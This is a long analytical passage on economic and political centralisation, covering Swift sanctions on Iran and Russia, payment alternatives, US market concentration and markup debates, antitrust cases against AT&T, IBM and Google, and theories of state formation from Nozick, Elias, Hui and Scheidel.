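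The two sides agree more about the long run than it seems. Farrell and Newman say networks resist change in the short to medium term but may change later. Before 1914, London was the hub of trade, finance and insurance, and Britain had a near monopoly on the communications that trade depended on. Britain planned to use this position to disrupt its enemies' economies, and Germany responded by developing wireless technology. Britain's advantage eventually disappeared, as Keohane and Nye would expect, but in finance another dominant hub replaced London.

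Having many hubs also doesn't necessarily limit the power of states, because one government can have authority over all of them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google compete for customers, who can move between them, but all three are American companies. A foreign government that divides its work among them is safer from outages and price increases, but just as exposed to an American court order or sanctions.

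### What happened to Iran and Russia

Iran is the strongest case for the chokepoint effect. It made reconnecting its banks to Swift a central demand in the talks that led to the 2015 nuclear agreement. But the EU also stopped buying Iranian oil in 2012, so it is hard to say how much of the pressure came from losing access to Swift.

In 2018, the United States left the agreement and demanded that Swift disconnect Iranian banks again. This time the EU objected. Farrell and Newman thought that united European opposition might have made it hard for the United States to act alone in 2012, because Swift is mainly in Europe. Yet Swift complied in 2018, saying it wanted to protect the stability of the financial system. Its location did little to protect it from American pressure, probably because the banks that own it need access to dollars.

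France, Germany and Britain then set up a payment channel called INSTEX so that European companies could trade with Iran without using dollars. It completed one transaction, for medical goods, before closing in 2023. Companies that did business in the United States had little reason to risk that business for the Iranian market. The United States had kept Europe from using an alternative, but it didn't get the better nuclear agreement it wanted, and Iran expanded its nuclear programme. Farrell and Newman (2021), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, a talk with the same title as their paper, add that a target may respond outside the network, and give Iranian attacks on oil tankers as an example.

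Russia had more warning. When Western politicians discussed cutting it off from Swift in 2014, President Putin said that the Americans were "cutting the branch they are sitting on". Russia's central bank began building its own messaging system, SPFS. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the EU ordered Swift to disconnect seven Russian banks, and later added others. The EU initially left Gazprombank connected so that European countries could pay for gas. Western governments also froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves.

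In April 2022, the International Monetary Fund forecast that the Russian economy would shrink by 8.5 per cent that year. It shrank by less than 2 per cent and grew again in 2023. SPFS, Russia's own messaging system, carried messages between Russian banks, and the country continued to earn money from oil and gas. This is evidence against the idea that disconnecting a large country's main banks from Swift will quickly cripple its economy. Some Russian banks stayed connected, so it doesn't show what complete exclusion would do.

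Access to dollars proved harder to replace than Swift's messaging system. In December 2023, the United States threatened sanctions against foreign banks that helped supply Russia's military industry. During 2024, banks in China, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates delayed or refused many Russian payments, including some in their own currencies. They could have sent the payment messages through another system, but they would not risk their accounts with American banks.

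Sanctions through the hub harmed both countries but did not produce the main policy change that the sanctioning states wanted, except perhaps in Iran in 2015. A chokepoint lets its holder punish a target, but whether the target gives in also depends on how much it values what it would have to give up.

### Alternatives in 2025 and 2026

Swift has kept growing. Its traffic rose by 12.1 per cent in 2024, which Payment Expert's *Does Swift still have the network effect that counts?* (2025) describes as the fastest growth in 15 years. In 2025, Swift reported another year of double-digit growth and a record day of more than 68 million messages, up from the previous year's record of 59.5 million. These totals include messages about securities as well as payments, so they don't measure Swift's share of international payments, but they make it unlikely that users are leaving in large numbers.

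The main alternative is China's Cross-Border Interbank Payment System (CIPS), which began in 2015 and settles payments in yuan. In 2024, it handled payments worth about 175 trillion yuan, over 40 per cent more than in 2023. There were about 8 million of these payments, roughly the number of messages that Swift carried in four hours, though this comparison understates CIPS's size because the payments were large and each can involve several messages. Many banks that use CIPS still send the related messages through Swift.

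A second project, mBridge, lets banks exchange digital currencies issued by central banks without going through correspondent banks in a third country. China was preparing its commercial launch in June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *China Takes on Swift With New Cross-Border Payment System* (2026). Members of BRICS, a group that includes China, Russia, India and Brazil, have discussed wider use of both systems. Even *Payment, currency ties to boost BRICS* (2026), from China Daily, a state-owned newspaper that favours the plan, predicts incremental progress. *SWIFT*, a news page from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that in October 2026 the Russian company A7 launched a service that links cryptocurrency with bank transfers.

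These systems avoid different parts of the existing network. SPFS replaces Swift's messages but doesn't provide dollars. CIPS avoids dollar clearing, but only if the recipient accepts yuan. Cryptocurrency payments can avoid banks for part of their route, although many use dollar-denominated tokens that the issuer can freeze. A country that wants to avoid American pressure entirely needs another messaging system, another currency and trading partners who accept both.

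The alternatives can also create new hubs. A bank that moves its payments to CIPS becomes less exposed to the United States and more exposed to China. Drezner's argument about suspicion also applies to CIPS, because it has had close ties to the Chinese state from the start and banks now know what a payment hub can be used for. Suspicion may slow its growth outside China's closest trading partners.

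### How much use drives others away?

Farrell and Newman expect states to stay in a network until staying does them more harm than good. We can think of an alternative system as insurance. Suppose a country would lose $50 billion if it were cut off from the hub, and a backup that prevented the loss would cost $1 billion a year. The backup is worth buying if the chance of being cut off is more than 2 per cent a year. If ten such countries split the cost equally, each pays $100 million a year, and the threshold falls to 0.2 per cent.

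This example implies that an exclusion matters to the extent that it changes other countries' estimates of their own risk, which depends more on who is excluded and why than on the number of exclusions. Cutting off a country that most others regard as an outlaw, with broad international support, may hardly change those estimates. The example also implies that the first countries to build a backup make it cheaper for the rest, so a hub can seem to use its power without consequences for years before many users respond at once.

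Changes in central banks' reserves are consistent with a limited reaction so far. The World Gold Council estimates that central banks bought more than 1,000 tonnes of gold in each year from 2022 to 2024, about twice the annual average of the previous decade. Gold held at home is harder for foreign governments to freeze. But the dollar's share of the foreign-currency reserves that central banks report to the International Monetary Fund fell only from about 59 per cent at the end of 2021 to 57 per cent in late 2025, much less than it fell in the two decades before the freeze.

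Traffic is a poor guide to how much power a hub has lost, however. A country with a working backup may still send 99 per cent of its payments through Swift because Swift is cheaper and reaches more banks. The United States can still learn from Swift's records of those payments, but its threat to exclude the country loses much of its force if the backup can handle the most important payments in an emergency. The chokepoint effect can therefore weaken long before the panopticon effect does, and while the hub is still growing.

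America's allies probably matter most to whether the network changes. Farrell and Newman, following Drezner's earlier argument, think the network would change fastest if European countries decided that the United States was misusing it. Unlike Iran or Russia, these countries have authority over important hubs and could offer others a credible substitute. INSTEX is a reason to doubt that they would succeed quickly. But the European Central Bank now cites dependence on American card companies as one of its reasons for creating a digital euro, so it is planning for a risk that few European officials took seriously in 2012.

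## Does dominance in markets grow and last?

Payments and communications have unusually strong network effects, so they may have centralised more than the rest of the economy. If size helped firms grow in every industry, the largest firms would be gaining share in most industries and keeping it for decades. Economists have measured concentration many times, mostly in the United States. They disagree about whether it has grown, largely because they define markets differently.

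### Larger shares for the largest firms

The US Economic Census, which collects firms' sales every five years, provides some of the most detailed evidence that concentration has grown. *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) uses it to follow 676 industries, most of them from 1982 to 2012. In an average five-year period, the four largest firms' share of an industry's sales rose by 2.3 percentage points in retail, 1.8 in finance, 1.0 in manufacturing and about 0.8 in services. The retail increase totals about 14 points over the thirty years.

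Autor and colleagues attribute the rise to "superstar" firms. When buyers can compare prices more easily, or when software makes a large business cheaper to run, the most productive firms take customers from the rest. Their data fit this explanation, because productivity grew faster in the industries that were becoming more concentrated.

Grullon, Larkin and Michaely (2019) studied companies listed on the stock market between 1972 and 2014. They found that more than 75 per cent of industries became more concentrated after the late 1990s, according to ITIF's *Monopoly Myths* (2020), which is critical of such studies. The average HHI rose by 90 per cent to about 1,650, roughly the level of an industry with six equal firms. Unlike Autor and colleagues, they found higher profit margins without any gain in efficiency, according to Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*. But their data leave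 out private companies, so an industry can look more concentrated when a firm leaves the stock market but stays in business.

Even after these increases, most industries in the census are far from having a single hub. In services, the four largest firms in an industry made 14 per cent of its sales on average. In an industry with that figure, the fourth-largest firm has at most 3.5 per cent of sales and no remaining firm can be larger, so there must be at least 29 firms.

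### Where one market ends and another begins

The census groups products by how firms make them, which is often a poor guide to what customers can choose between. Paint cans and soft-drink cans are in the same industry because both are metal, while glass drink bottles are in a second industry and plastic ones in a third.

Benkard, Yurukoglu and Zhang (2023), in *Concentration in Product Markets*, avoided this problem by using an annual survey of the brands that about 25,000 American consumers buy. They followed 336 narrow markets, such as toothpaste and car rental, from 1994 to 2019, and counted brands with the same owner as one firm. The median HHI fell from 2,362 to 2,045, which is equivalent to going from 4.2 equal-sized firms to 4.9. When they grouped the same markets into 19 broad sectors, they found that concentration had risen over the period.

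Rossi-Hansberg, Sarte and Trachter (2021) similarly found that concentration rose nationally but fell locally from 1990 to 2014. This result is less secure because the company supplying the data had estimated most of the local sales figures, as Shapiro and Yurukoglu (2024) point out in *Trends in Competition in the United States*. Benkard, Yurukoglu and Zhang found that both local and national concentration fell in the narrowly defined markets they studied.

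Shapiro and Yurukoglu use hardware stores to explain how national concentration can rise while local concentration falls. In their example, 100 cities of equal size each have one hardware store, all with different owners. Two national chains then replace these stores, and each chain has half the sales in every city. Similarly, ten products might each have two specialist makers, until five large firms replace all twenty specialists and share every market equally.

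| Where the HHI is measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware stores in one city | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Hardware stores in the whole country | 100 | 5,000 |
| Makers of one product | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| Makers of all ten products | 500 | 2,000 |

Shoppers have more choice in both examples, even though fewer firms remain. The narrow figures are better for questions about prices, because a shopper in Chicago can't easily buy a hammer in Dallas. But the broad figures matter for whether one actor becomes central to an economy. The bankruptcy of a hardware chain now affects 100 cities, whereas the bankruptcy of a single store used to affect one. A toolmaker that once had 100 possible customers now has two. Shapiro and Yurukoglu say they are not assessing the political power of large firms, which may also depend more on a firm's total size than on its share of each local market.

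The narrow figures still show a high level of concentration, since the median market in the consumer survey is above the American threshold of 1,800. The survey also leaves out most of what businesses sell to each other, including much of the infrastructure behind finance and communications.

### What markups add

A markup is the ratio of a product's price to its marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit. It is a more direct sign of market power than market share, because a firm with strong competitors can't keep its price far above cost. *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger, 2020) estimates that the average markup of listed American firms rose from 1.21 in 1980 to 1.61 in 2016. The median didn't change. The increase came mainly from firms whose markups were already high and from a shift of sales towards those firms.

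Company accounts don't report marginal cost, so De Loecker and colleagues inferred markups from a formula:

markup = θ × sales / cost of goods sold

Here θ is the percentage by which output grows when a firm uses 1 per cent more of the inputs counted in the cost of goods sold. If θ is 0.85, sales are $100 million and the cost of goods sold is $70 million, the markup is 1.21. If the firm's accountants reclassify $17 million of that cost as overheads, the markup rises to 1.60, although no price has changed. *A Celebration of Concentration*, a critical reply to Shapiro and Yurukoglu in The Sling, argues that this would distort the trend in markups only if firms had changed how they classify costs.

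The sample is a more serious problem. Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu (2026) found that the paper's code dropped 27 per cent of the available observations, which the article didn't mention. Most of these lacked a separate figure for overheads, which the formula doesn't need. When they restored the dropped observations and left out financial firms, the average markup rose only from a little under 1.30 in the mid-1980s to about 1.35 by 2016.

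Financial firms' markups rise steeply in the full data, but much of the rise comes from accounting. The database counts the interest they earn as sales but usually doesn't count the interest they pay as a cost of goods sold. By this method, the mortgage company Fannie Mae had a markup of 2,130 per cent in 2016.

De Loecker and colleagues replied that outliers among drug companies explained the different result. Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu then removed the drug industry and found that this made little difference. In a later review, *The Macroeconomics of Market Power*, De Loecker and Eeckhout still maintain that markups have risen. Sales shifted towards firms with high markups in both versions of the data, but a large increase in markups across the whole economy now looks doubtful.

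Even the original figures don't imply that firms kept most of the difference as profit. The economist Chad Syverson used a relationship between markups, costs and profits in the Kansas City Fed's *Panel on Changing Market Structure and Implications for Monetary Policy*:

profit as a share of sales = 1 − (average cost / marginal cost) / markup

De Loecker and colleagues estimate that the average profit rate rose from 1 per cent in 1980 to 8 per cent at the end of the period. The 1980 markup of 1.21 and profit rate of 1 per cent imply that average cost was 1.2 times marginal cost. Had that ratio stayed the same, the later markup of 1.61 would have produced a profit rate of 25 per cent. The actual rate of 8 per cent implies that the ratio rose to about 1.5. This is a rough calculation from averages, but it suggests that most of the increase in the markup covered fixed costs such as software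 and research. The same figures could therefore be a sign of growing economies of scale, which are one reason hubs form.

### Better firms or weaker competition?

Syverson, Shapiro, and Berry, Gaynor and Scott Morton all warned in 2019 against treating concentration as a measure of market power. In Akimitsu's summary, their conclusions depend on how economists define and measure market power, and concentration can rise because efficient firms win customers. Shapiro and Yurukoglu give the example of a market where the four largest firms' share has grown from 50 to 90 per cent. Customers gained if those firms grew by offering better products and lower prices, but lost if the firms bought their competitors and raised prices, and market shares alone can't show which happened.

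Other evidence favours the benign explanation for at least part of the trend. Shapiro and Yurukoglu cite Ganapati's finding that output and productivity grew more in industries where concentration increased more. They also note that the four largest firms' share rose by 4 to 7 points in similar data for Europe, where many critics of American policy consider enforcement stricter. Lax American enforcement is therefore unlikely to be the main cause. *Rising Market Power*, a review of long-run studies of single industries, concludes that most change over decades came from technology.

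The Sling objects that Shapiro and Yurukoglu demand more detailed evidence than any study of the whole economy could provide. It adds that many large firms gained power by buying other companies. Google bought the advertising company DoubleClick, Facebook bought Instagram, and Amazon has made 117 acquisitions since 1998. The Sling also notes that Shapiro has consulted for Amazon, Apple and Google, which is a reason to check his argument carefully but doesn't refute it. The acquisitions are a better objection, though they can't establish how large these firms would have become without buying other companies.

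The two sides disagree less about the industries that matter most here. In an earlier paper, quoted in Conversable Economist's *the skeptical view in favor of an antitrust push* (2018), Shapiro said his doubts about the national figures didn't extend to evidence about particular markets, including some in financial services, telecommunications and information technology. In several of these sectors, he wrote, there was far more detailed evidence that concentration had increased or competition had declined.

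### How long leaders stay on top

A market can stay concentrated while its leaders change. The economist Mark Perry counted only 52 companies that were on both the first Fortune 500 list of large American companies, in 1955, and the 2019 list. That is equivalent to losing about 3.5 per cent of the remaining original companies each year. This rate overstates how often leaders fail, because some companies left the list by merging and others were displaced when Fortune added service companies in 1995. But a firm can lose first place in its market and remain on the list for decades, so the rate also leaves out some changes of leader.

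In the consumer survey, concentration fell most in the markets that had been most concentrated. Shapiro and Yurukoglu report that mergers raised concentration, but customers moving between existing firms lowered it by more. In terms of the growth models, larger firms' advantage in attracting customers was probably too weak to produce a single winner in these markets. But most of these markets are for products like motor oil and mouthwash, which don't become more useful when other people buy them.

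Leaders may also have become harder to displace. Covarrubias, Gutiérrez and Philippon (2020) concluded that concentration in the 1990s mostly reflected tougher competition and more productive leaders, but that leaders became more entrenched after 2000, with higher prices and less investment. If they are right, data that combine the two periods will make today's leaders look less secure than they are.

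Averages like these are a poor guide to the few firms that come to dominate a whole network. AT&T, IBM and Google each did so, for different reasons.

### AT&T and the limits of a break-up

AT&T began with a legal monopoly based on Alexander Graham Bell's telephone patents. After the main patents expired in 1893 and 1894, thousands of independent companies entered the market, and by 1907 they had nearly half of America's telephones. AT&T had the best long-distance network, which gave customers a good reason to choose it. But it also refused to connect many independents to that network, and bought others.

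The government first restrained AT&T and then helped it. In 1913, AT&T agreed to connect independent telephone companies to its long-distance lines and limit its purchases of competitors. In 1921, Congress allowed telephone companies to merge if regulators approved. By the 1930s, AT&T had about four fifths of American telephones, and regulators largely protected it from competition in return for control over its prices. Customers wanted to reach as many people as possible, which would have favoured a single connected network, but different companies could have owned parts of it.

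AT&T's monopoly ended after microwave radio made it practical to carry long-distance calls without the company's cables. A competitor, MCI, won permission to do this in 1969. The government sued AT&T in 1974, and under a settlement the company split off its local telephone businesses into seven regional companies in 1984. AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90 per cent to about half by the mid-1990s.

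The local companies kept their monopolies longer, because no competitor had its own wire into most homes. Later mergers combined four of the seven under the AT&T name and two more in Verizon. The break-up therefore worked best where a new technology had already made competition possible and where competitors could connect to the same customers.

The break-up of Standard Oil, the most famous in American history, also came after competition had returned. The company had grown largely by buying other refiners and obtaining secret discounts from railways, and at its peak it controlled around 90 per cent of American oil refining. By the time the Supreme Court ordered its break-up in 1911, its share had fallen to less than two thirds.

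### IBM and the hub that replaced it

IBM had roughly 70 per cent of the computer market in the mid-1960s. Military contracts had paid for some of its early work, but customers also had good reasons to choose it. From 1964, it sold a family of compatible machines, so a bank that outgrew one could buy a larger one and keep its software. That software also made it expensive to switch to another manufacturer. IBM's competitors complained that it sold hardware, software and services as a package, which made it hard for them to sell any one part.

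The government sued IBM in 1969 and dropped the case in 1982. By then, personal computers were becoming important. IBM had introduced its own in 1981, with an operating system from Microsoft and a processor from Intel. Because Microsoft was free to sell its system to others, companies such as Compaq could make machines that ran the same programs. IBM lost about $8 billion in 1993 and sold its personal-computer business to Lenovo in 2005.

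IBM's decline is good evidence that market leaders can fall, but weak evidence that power disperses when they do. IBM kept its original market, and many banks still use its mainframes, but a larger market for personal computers grew up beside it. Microsoft soon became the hub of that market, because users and programmers all wanted the operating system that the others had. In 2000, a judge ordered Microsoft's break-up for illegally protecting this position, but an appeals court overturned the order a year later. Microsoft was still central enough in November 2026 that its outage disrupted courts, hospitals and police forces.

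### Google search and the price of being the default

Google entered a market with many competitors in the late 1990s and beat them with better results and a cleaner page. Even Vaheesan (2026), whose employer filed briefs against Google, says in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* that it captured the market by making a superior tool. The Roosevelt Institute (2018) put the HHI, a measure of market concentration, at 5,105 for internet search in 2010. By 2020, Google had about 90 per cent of American searches, which alone implies an HHI of about 8,100. The two figures may not measure shares in the same way, but concentration clearly increased.

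In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly. He accepted that Google had the best search engine, but it had also paid Apple, Samsung and other companies $26.3 billion in 2021, mostly to be the default on their phones and browsers. About half of American searches came through products covered by these contracts. Bing had about 80 per cent of searches on Microsoft's Edge browser, where it is the default. Some of that share may be because people who dislike Bing avoid Edge, but the default probably explains part of it too.

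An experiment by Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2025) helps to separate quality from habit as reasons for using Google. When they required Google users on desktop computers to choose a search engine, Bing's share rose by only 1.1 percentage points. But when they paid users to try Bing for two weeks, 33 per cent of those who accepted wanted to keep using it afterwards. Most people evidently choose Google when asked, but some do so without knowing how good Bing is, because the default keeps them from finding out.

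The payments can also be self-reinforcing. If Google earns 10 cents from an average search and a smaller competitor earns 6 because it has fewer advertisers, Google can pay Apple 7 cents a search to be the default and still make money. The competitor would lose money at that rate, even if its results were equally good. Google rose mostly because customers chose it, but contracts that customers never saw have helped it stay dominant.

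In September 2025, Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors, but let it keep paying for default placement. Both sides have appealed. The government wants the appeals court to reverse the decision on payments, as MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports. A group of states argues that unless these payments are banned, Google can use the gains from its past anticompetitive conduct to buy future default placement, according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*.

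Google wants the whole search monopoly verdict overturned, arguing that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws" (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that Google and the Justice Department jointly asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December 2026.

Courts have been reluctant to break up other technology companies too. In September 2026, Judge Leonie Brinkema declined to make Google sell parts of its advertising business, although she had found it held illegal monopolies there. In November 2025, another judge rejected the Federal Trade Commission's attempt to separate Instagram and WhatsApp from Meta, because competition from TikTok and YouTube meant Meta no longer had a monopoly. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* counts three failed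 breakup attempts in total, with trials of Amazon and Apple still to come.

### From one market to a whole economy

One firm can dominate a market for decades, but dominating an economy would require it to lead in many markets at once. Census data show that leading firms became less spread across industries between 1982 and 2012. The largest firm in an average industry also operated in 13 others in 1982, but in fewer than 9 by 2012. The data cover 676 industries, yet a firm among the top four in one was also among the top four in an average of only 0.37 others in 1982 and 0.24 in 2012. Autor and colleagues describe companies like Amazon, which have become dominant in several industries, as exceptions.

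This is compatible with the finding that concentration rose in broad sectors and fell in narrow markets. A deodorant maker that starts selling mouthwash and sunscreen enters two new markets as the consumer survey defines them, but stays in the same census industry. Firms often expanded into similar products, which is much easier than entering an unrelated industry such as banking.

But counting industries can understate a firm's reach. The census may place a cloud company that supplies banks, hospitals and telephone networks in only one or two industries, even though firms in hundreds of others depend on it. The figures also end in 2012, before much of the recent growth of the largest technology companies. They are good evidence that leading firms don't generally spread across the economy, but they can't rule out that one firm could.

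Such a firm would also have to expand before it lost its original lead. AT&T dominated telephones for most of a century, with the government's help, but a 1956 settlement with the government largely kept it out of other businesses. IBM dominated computing for about three decades but failed to control even the next generation of computers. Google has led search for more than twenty years and has used its profits to enter many other markets, but it is only third in cloud computing. The record makes long dominance of one network quite plausible, especially where the leader can pay to keep its position. It gives much less support to the claim that one firm will come to dominate across an economy. That firm would need a stronger way to carry its advantage from one market to the next than any of these companies had.

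## Have states consolidated in the same way?

States have gone further than any of these companies. A modern state runs the army, the courts and the tax system within its borders, and usually issues the currency. States have also absorbed each other. The sociologist Charles Tilly estimated that Europe had about 500 more or less independent political units in 1500 and about 25 in 1900.

The philosopher Robert Nozick and the sociologist Norbert Elias each explained how a monopoly of force could arise without anyone intending to create one. Nozick described customers moving to the strongest protector, and Elias described rivals eliminating each other.

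### How customers could create a state

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick imagined people who have rights but no government to enforce them. A state then develops in stages.

1. People who enforce their own rights judge in their own favour, take too much revenge and start feuds. For safety, they form groups whose members all come to each other's aid.
2. Members tire of being on call, and quarrelsome ones abuse the arrangement. People therefore hire professionals, and several protection agencies compete in the same area.
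3. Clients of different agencies get into disputes, and the agencies disagree about who is right. If one agency always wins the fights that follow, the loser's clients switch to it. If each wins near its own headquarters, people move house or change agency until each agency has its own territory. If the two are evenly matched, they agree to take such cases to a common court.
4. Almost everyone in the area now lives under one system of enforcement, which Nozick called the dominant protective association. It forbids the remaining independents to use unreliable methods of justice against its clients, and nobody else is strong enough to enforce such a ban.
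5. The ban leaves the independents less able to defend themselves, so the association owes them compensation. The cheapest form is to protect them too. The association has become a minimal state, which protects everyone in its territory from force, theft and fraud.

Nozick argued that competition doesn't keep several protection agencies in business, because the value of an agency's protection depends on how strong the other agencies are. An agency only slightly weaker than its rival may lose every fight, whereas a slightly slower car still gets its owner to work. Suppose two agencies have 60,000 and 40,000 clients, disputes arise at random, and the larger agency always wins. A client of the smaller agency can enforce claims against only 40 per cent of people. If half of its clients switch to the larger one, that falls to 20 per cent, and the rest have even more reason to switch.

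Nozick wanted to show that a state could arise this way without violating anyone's rights, not that any real state had. His argument doesn't lead to a world government, because protection agencies that each win their fights near home become neighbouring monopolies.

### Could the agencies stay separate?

In the summary by Essential Scholars (2023), agencies that usually agree tend to merge for efficiency, while those that fight tend to do so until one wins or to merge to avoid the losses from fighting. Murray Rothbard, an economist who wanted to abolish the state, attacked each stage of the argument in *Robert Nozick and the Immaculate Conception of the State*, published in Mises Daily.

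The main difficulty with Nozick's argument is that he counted agencies sharing a common court as parts of a single federal system. They could remain separate businesses, as telephone companies do when they agree to connect each other's calls. Such agreements would stop a small agency from losing clients because of its size.

Whether the agreement lasts may depend on how many agencies there are. The economist David Friedman argued that two or three could conspire to become a government, but 10,000 could not, because customers would leave any group that tried. Tyler Cowen replied in 1992 that the number matters less than it seems, because agencies that can jointly punish a member for ignoring the court can also punish a newcomer for charging less.

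Medieval Iceland came close to a real test. From about 930 it had a common law and common courts but no king, and a few dozen chieftains offered support in legal disputes. A farmer could change chieftain, and chieftains could sell their positions. Power stayed divided for well over two centuries, which supports Friedman. But by the early thirteenth century, a handful of families had acquired most of the chieftaincies, largely through purchase, inheritance and force, and were fighting each other. In the 1260s the Icelanders accepted an outside monopolist, the king of Norway, as their ruler.

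### Elias's monopoly mechanism

*The Civilizing Process* (Elias, 1939) starts with warriors instead of customers. Elwell describes the mechanism in *Norbert Elias*. Many units of roughly equal power compete for scarce resources, above all land. The winners take over the losers' resources and compete with other winners, while the losers become dependents. Eventually everyone depends on a single unit.

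None of the competitors has to want this result. A lord who is content with his estate still has to worry when a neighbour doubles his, because the neighbour can now afford a larger army. The lord's safest course may be to expand first, which gives the next neighbour the same worry.

The mechanism works even if larger lordships have only a small advantage. If 100 lordships fight and each war removes one, 99 wars leave one lordship, even if a coin toss decides every war. An advantage of size makes the process faster and the winner easier to predict. The argument holds only if lordships rarely split and new ones rarely appear.

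Elias knew that for centuries states kept splitting. A victorious lord rewarded his followers with land, his heirs did the same, and the followers' families became independent lords who started the contest again. Money ended this cycle because a king who collected taxes could pay soldiers wages instead of giving them land, so a soldier who left took no territory with him. Firearms and massed infantry made knights less useful, while better administration and transport let a king govern more distant land.

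France fits this account well. In the early twelfth century, its kings controlled little beyond the area around Paris and Orléans. They took Normandy from the English king in 1204 and the duchy of Burgundy in 1477, and formally joined Brittany to the crown in 1532.

Elias thought that a monopoly also changes after it forms. The ruler needs officials to run it, and the larger it grows, the more he depends on them. Over time they gain a say in spending its income, so a king's private monopoly can become a public one that a parliament controls. Elwell notes that Elias specified no limits to this sharing. His account is a reason not to assume that one person commands everything that passes through a centre, but it fits some European monarchies better than it fits dictatorships that have lasted for generations.

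*The Theory of the Civilizing Process and Its Discontents* (Goudsblom, 1994) lists four common objections to Elias's wider theory. The first is that it is teleological, meaning it treats history as heading towards a goal. The mechanism itself isn't teleological, because it relies only on what competitors fear at the time. But Elias also called the movement towards monopoly inevitable, and that doesn't follow from the mechanism without a reason why states won't stop fighting or break apart.

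He expected the same process to continue between states until central organisations governed larger areas. In the 1980s, he warned that the United States and the Soviet Union were drifting towards nuclear war. Instead, the Soviet Union, one of the last two competitors, split into 15 states in 1991 without such a war. Nuclear weapons had made it very hard for either side to eliminate the other and survive.

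### Why China united and Europe didn't

In the seventh century BC, well over a hundred states shared what is now northern and central China. By the Warring States period, which Broadstreet's *Why War Didn't Make the Chinese State* dates to 475–221 BC, seven major ones remained. Between 230 and 221 BC, the western state of Qin conquered the other six. Europe also had centuries of war and ended up with far fewer states, but nobody conquered all of it.

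*Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (Hui, 2004) compares China from 656 to 221 BC with Europe from 1495 to 1815. Scholars of international relations usually expect two things to stop a conqueror: threatened states form alliances, and each new conquest is harder to win and hold than the last. Hui argued that a conqueror can overcome both, so the outcome depends on both sides' strategies.

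Alliances are vulnerable because each member would prefer the others to do the fighting. Suppose the strongest state has 40 units of military strength and four rivals have 15 each. Together, the rivals are stronger by 60 to 40. If one stays out, the other three still lead by 45 to 40, so each is tempted to be that one. But if two stay out, the two that fight lose by 40 to 30. If the winner can use everything it captures, it then has 70 units against the 30 held by the two states that stayed out.

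Qin tried to split its opponents by making peace with distant states while attacking nearby ones, and by bribing ministers in other states. Qi, the easternmost state, stayed out of the final wars while Qin defeated the others, and was then the last to fall.

Policy also affects how much holding territory weakens a state. In the example, if the winner has to use 15 of its original 40 units to garrison its conquests and gains nothing from them, it has only 25 to send against the remaining 30. Hui therefore strongly emphasises "self-strengthening reforms", which let a state raise its own army and taxes and appoint its own officials. From 356 BC, the minister Shang Yang registered Qin's households, promoted soldiers for success in battle and weakened the hereditary nobility. Broadstreet describes the resulting centralised bureaucracy as the world's first of its kind.

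European rulers often raised armies quickly by hiring mercenaries, borrowing from bankers and selling government offices. These methods gave soldiers, lenders and office-holders power over the ruler and made conquests harder to exploit.

The historian Walter Scheidel puts more weight on geography. According to an extract from his *Escape from Rome* (2019) on the blog Marginal Revolution, he classified East Asia as dominated by one power in 68 per cent of the years between 220 BC and 1875, and Europe as having a balanced system in 98 per cent of the years he considered. Rome ruled more than 80 per cent of Europe's population, but no later power there ruled more than about 20 per cent.

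China at first had one main centre of population, the Central Plain in the north, and later a second in the Yangzi basin. Europe had several smaller ones, according to Esoteric Revue's (2019) summary of Scheidel's book. In an article for Rorotoko, Scheidel also points to the effects of coastlines, mountain ranges and large flood plains. A ruler who held the Central Plain could feed a larger army than any rival, but in Europe even the ruler of the Paris basin faced comparable powers across the Alps, the Pyrenees and the Channel.

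Northern China also bordered the steppe, the grassland from which mounted nomads raided farming regions. States there needed large armies and could turn them on the south. According to Reason's review, closeness to the steppe is Scheidel's main explanation of where empires form. Other regions offer some support. The Middle East and South Asia, which were more exposed to the steppe than western Europe, had more empires, while Southeast Asia was less exposed and stayed divided. But this compares only a few regions, which also differ in many other ways.

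Hui's and Scheidel's explanations answer somewhat different questions. Qin's reforms and diplomacy can explain why China united in 221 BC after centuries of division. Geography can't, because it hadn't changed. But the Qin empire fell in 206 BC, after only 15 years, so its reforms and diplomacy can't easily explain why China reunited several times after later collapses. Scheidel also recognises that institutions mattered. Medieval European kings relied on nobles to bring small forces, while Chinese governments used censuses to conscript huge armies.

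Japan's states went through a contest similar to the one Qin won. The Scholar's Stage's *Darwin and War in Ancient China, Sengoku Japan, and Early Modern Europe* describes how, during Japan's age of civil war, massed infantry replaced noble cavalry, governments became more centralised and the number of states fell. Toyotomi Hideyoshi completed the country's unification in 1590.

Both unifications were partly planned. The philosopher Mencius had taught in the fourth century BC that stability lay in unity, and by the 230s BC Qin's king, who became the First Emperor, was clearly trying to conquer all the other states. Elias's mechanism better explains the earlier centuries, when dozens of rulers annexed their neighbours with little prospect of ruling all of China.

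### How often one power came to dominate

Comparing only China and Europe can't show which outcome is normal. Balance-of-power theory holds that states will act together against any power that threatens to dominate, so one power should rarely succeed. Most of the evidence for this came from modern Europe. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) tests the theory with eight case studies of ancient and non-European systems. Hui was one of its nine authors.

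In the companion book, *The Balance of Power in World History*, Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007) asked whether power stayed divided in each system, and whether states at least behaved as the theory predicts, by forming alliances against the leader, building up their own strength and copying the leader's methods. A system whose states tried to balance and failed could therefore count as partial support. The eight studies covered seven systems, because two dealt with Rome.

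| System | Period | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Middle East | 900–600 BC | Assyria dominated the region, then collapsed |
| Greece and Persia | 5th century BC | Persia failed to conquer mainland Greece |
| Mediterranean | Around 200 BC | Rome began to defeat all its main rivals |
| India | 600–232 BC | The Maurya empire took over most of the subcontinent |
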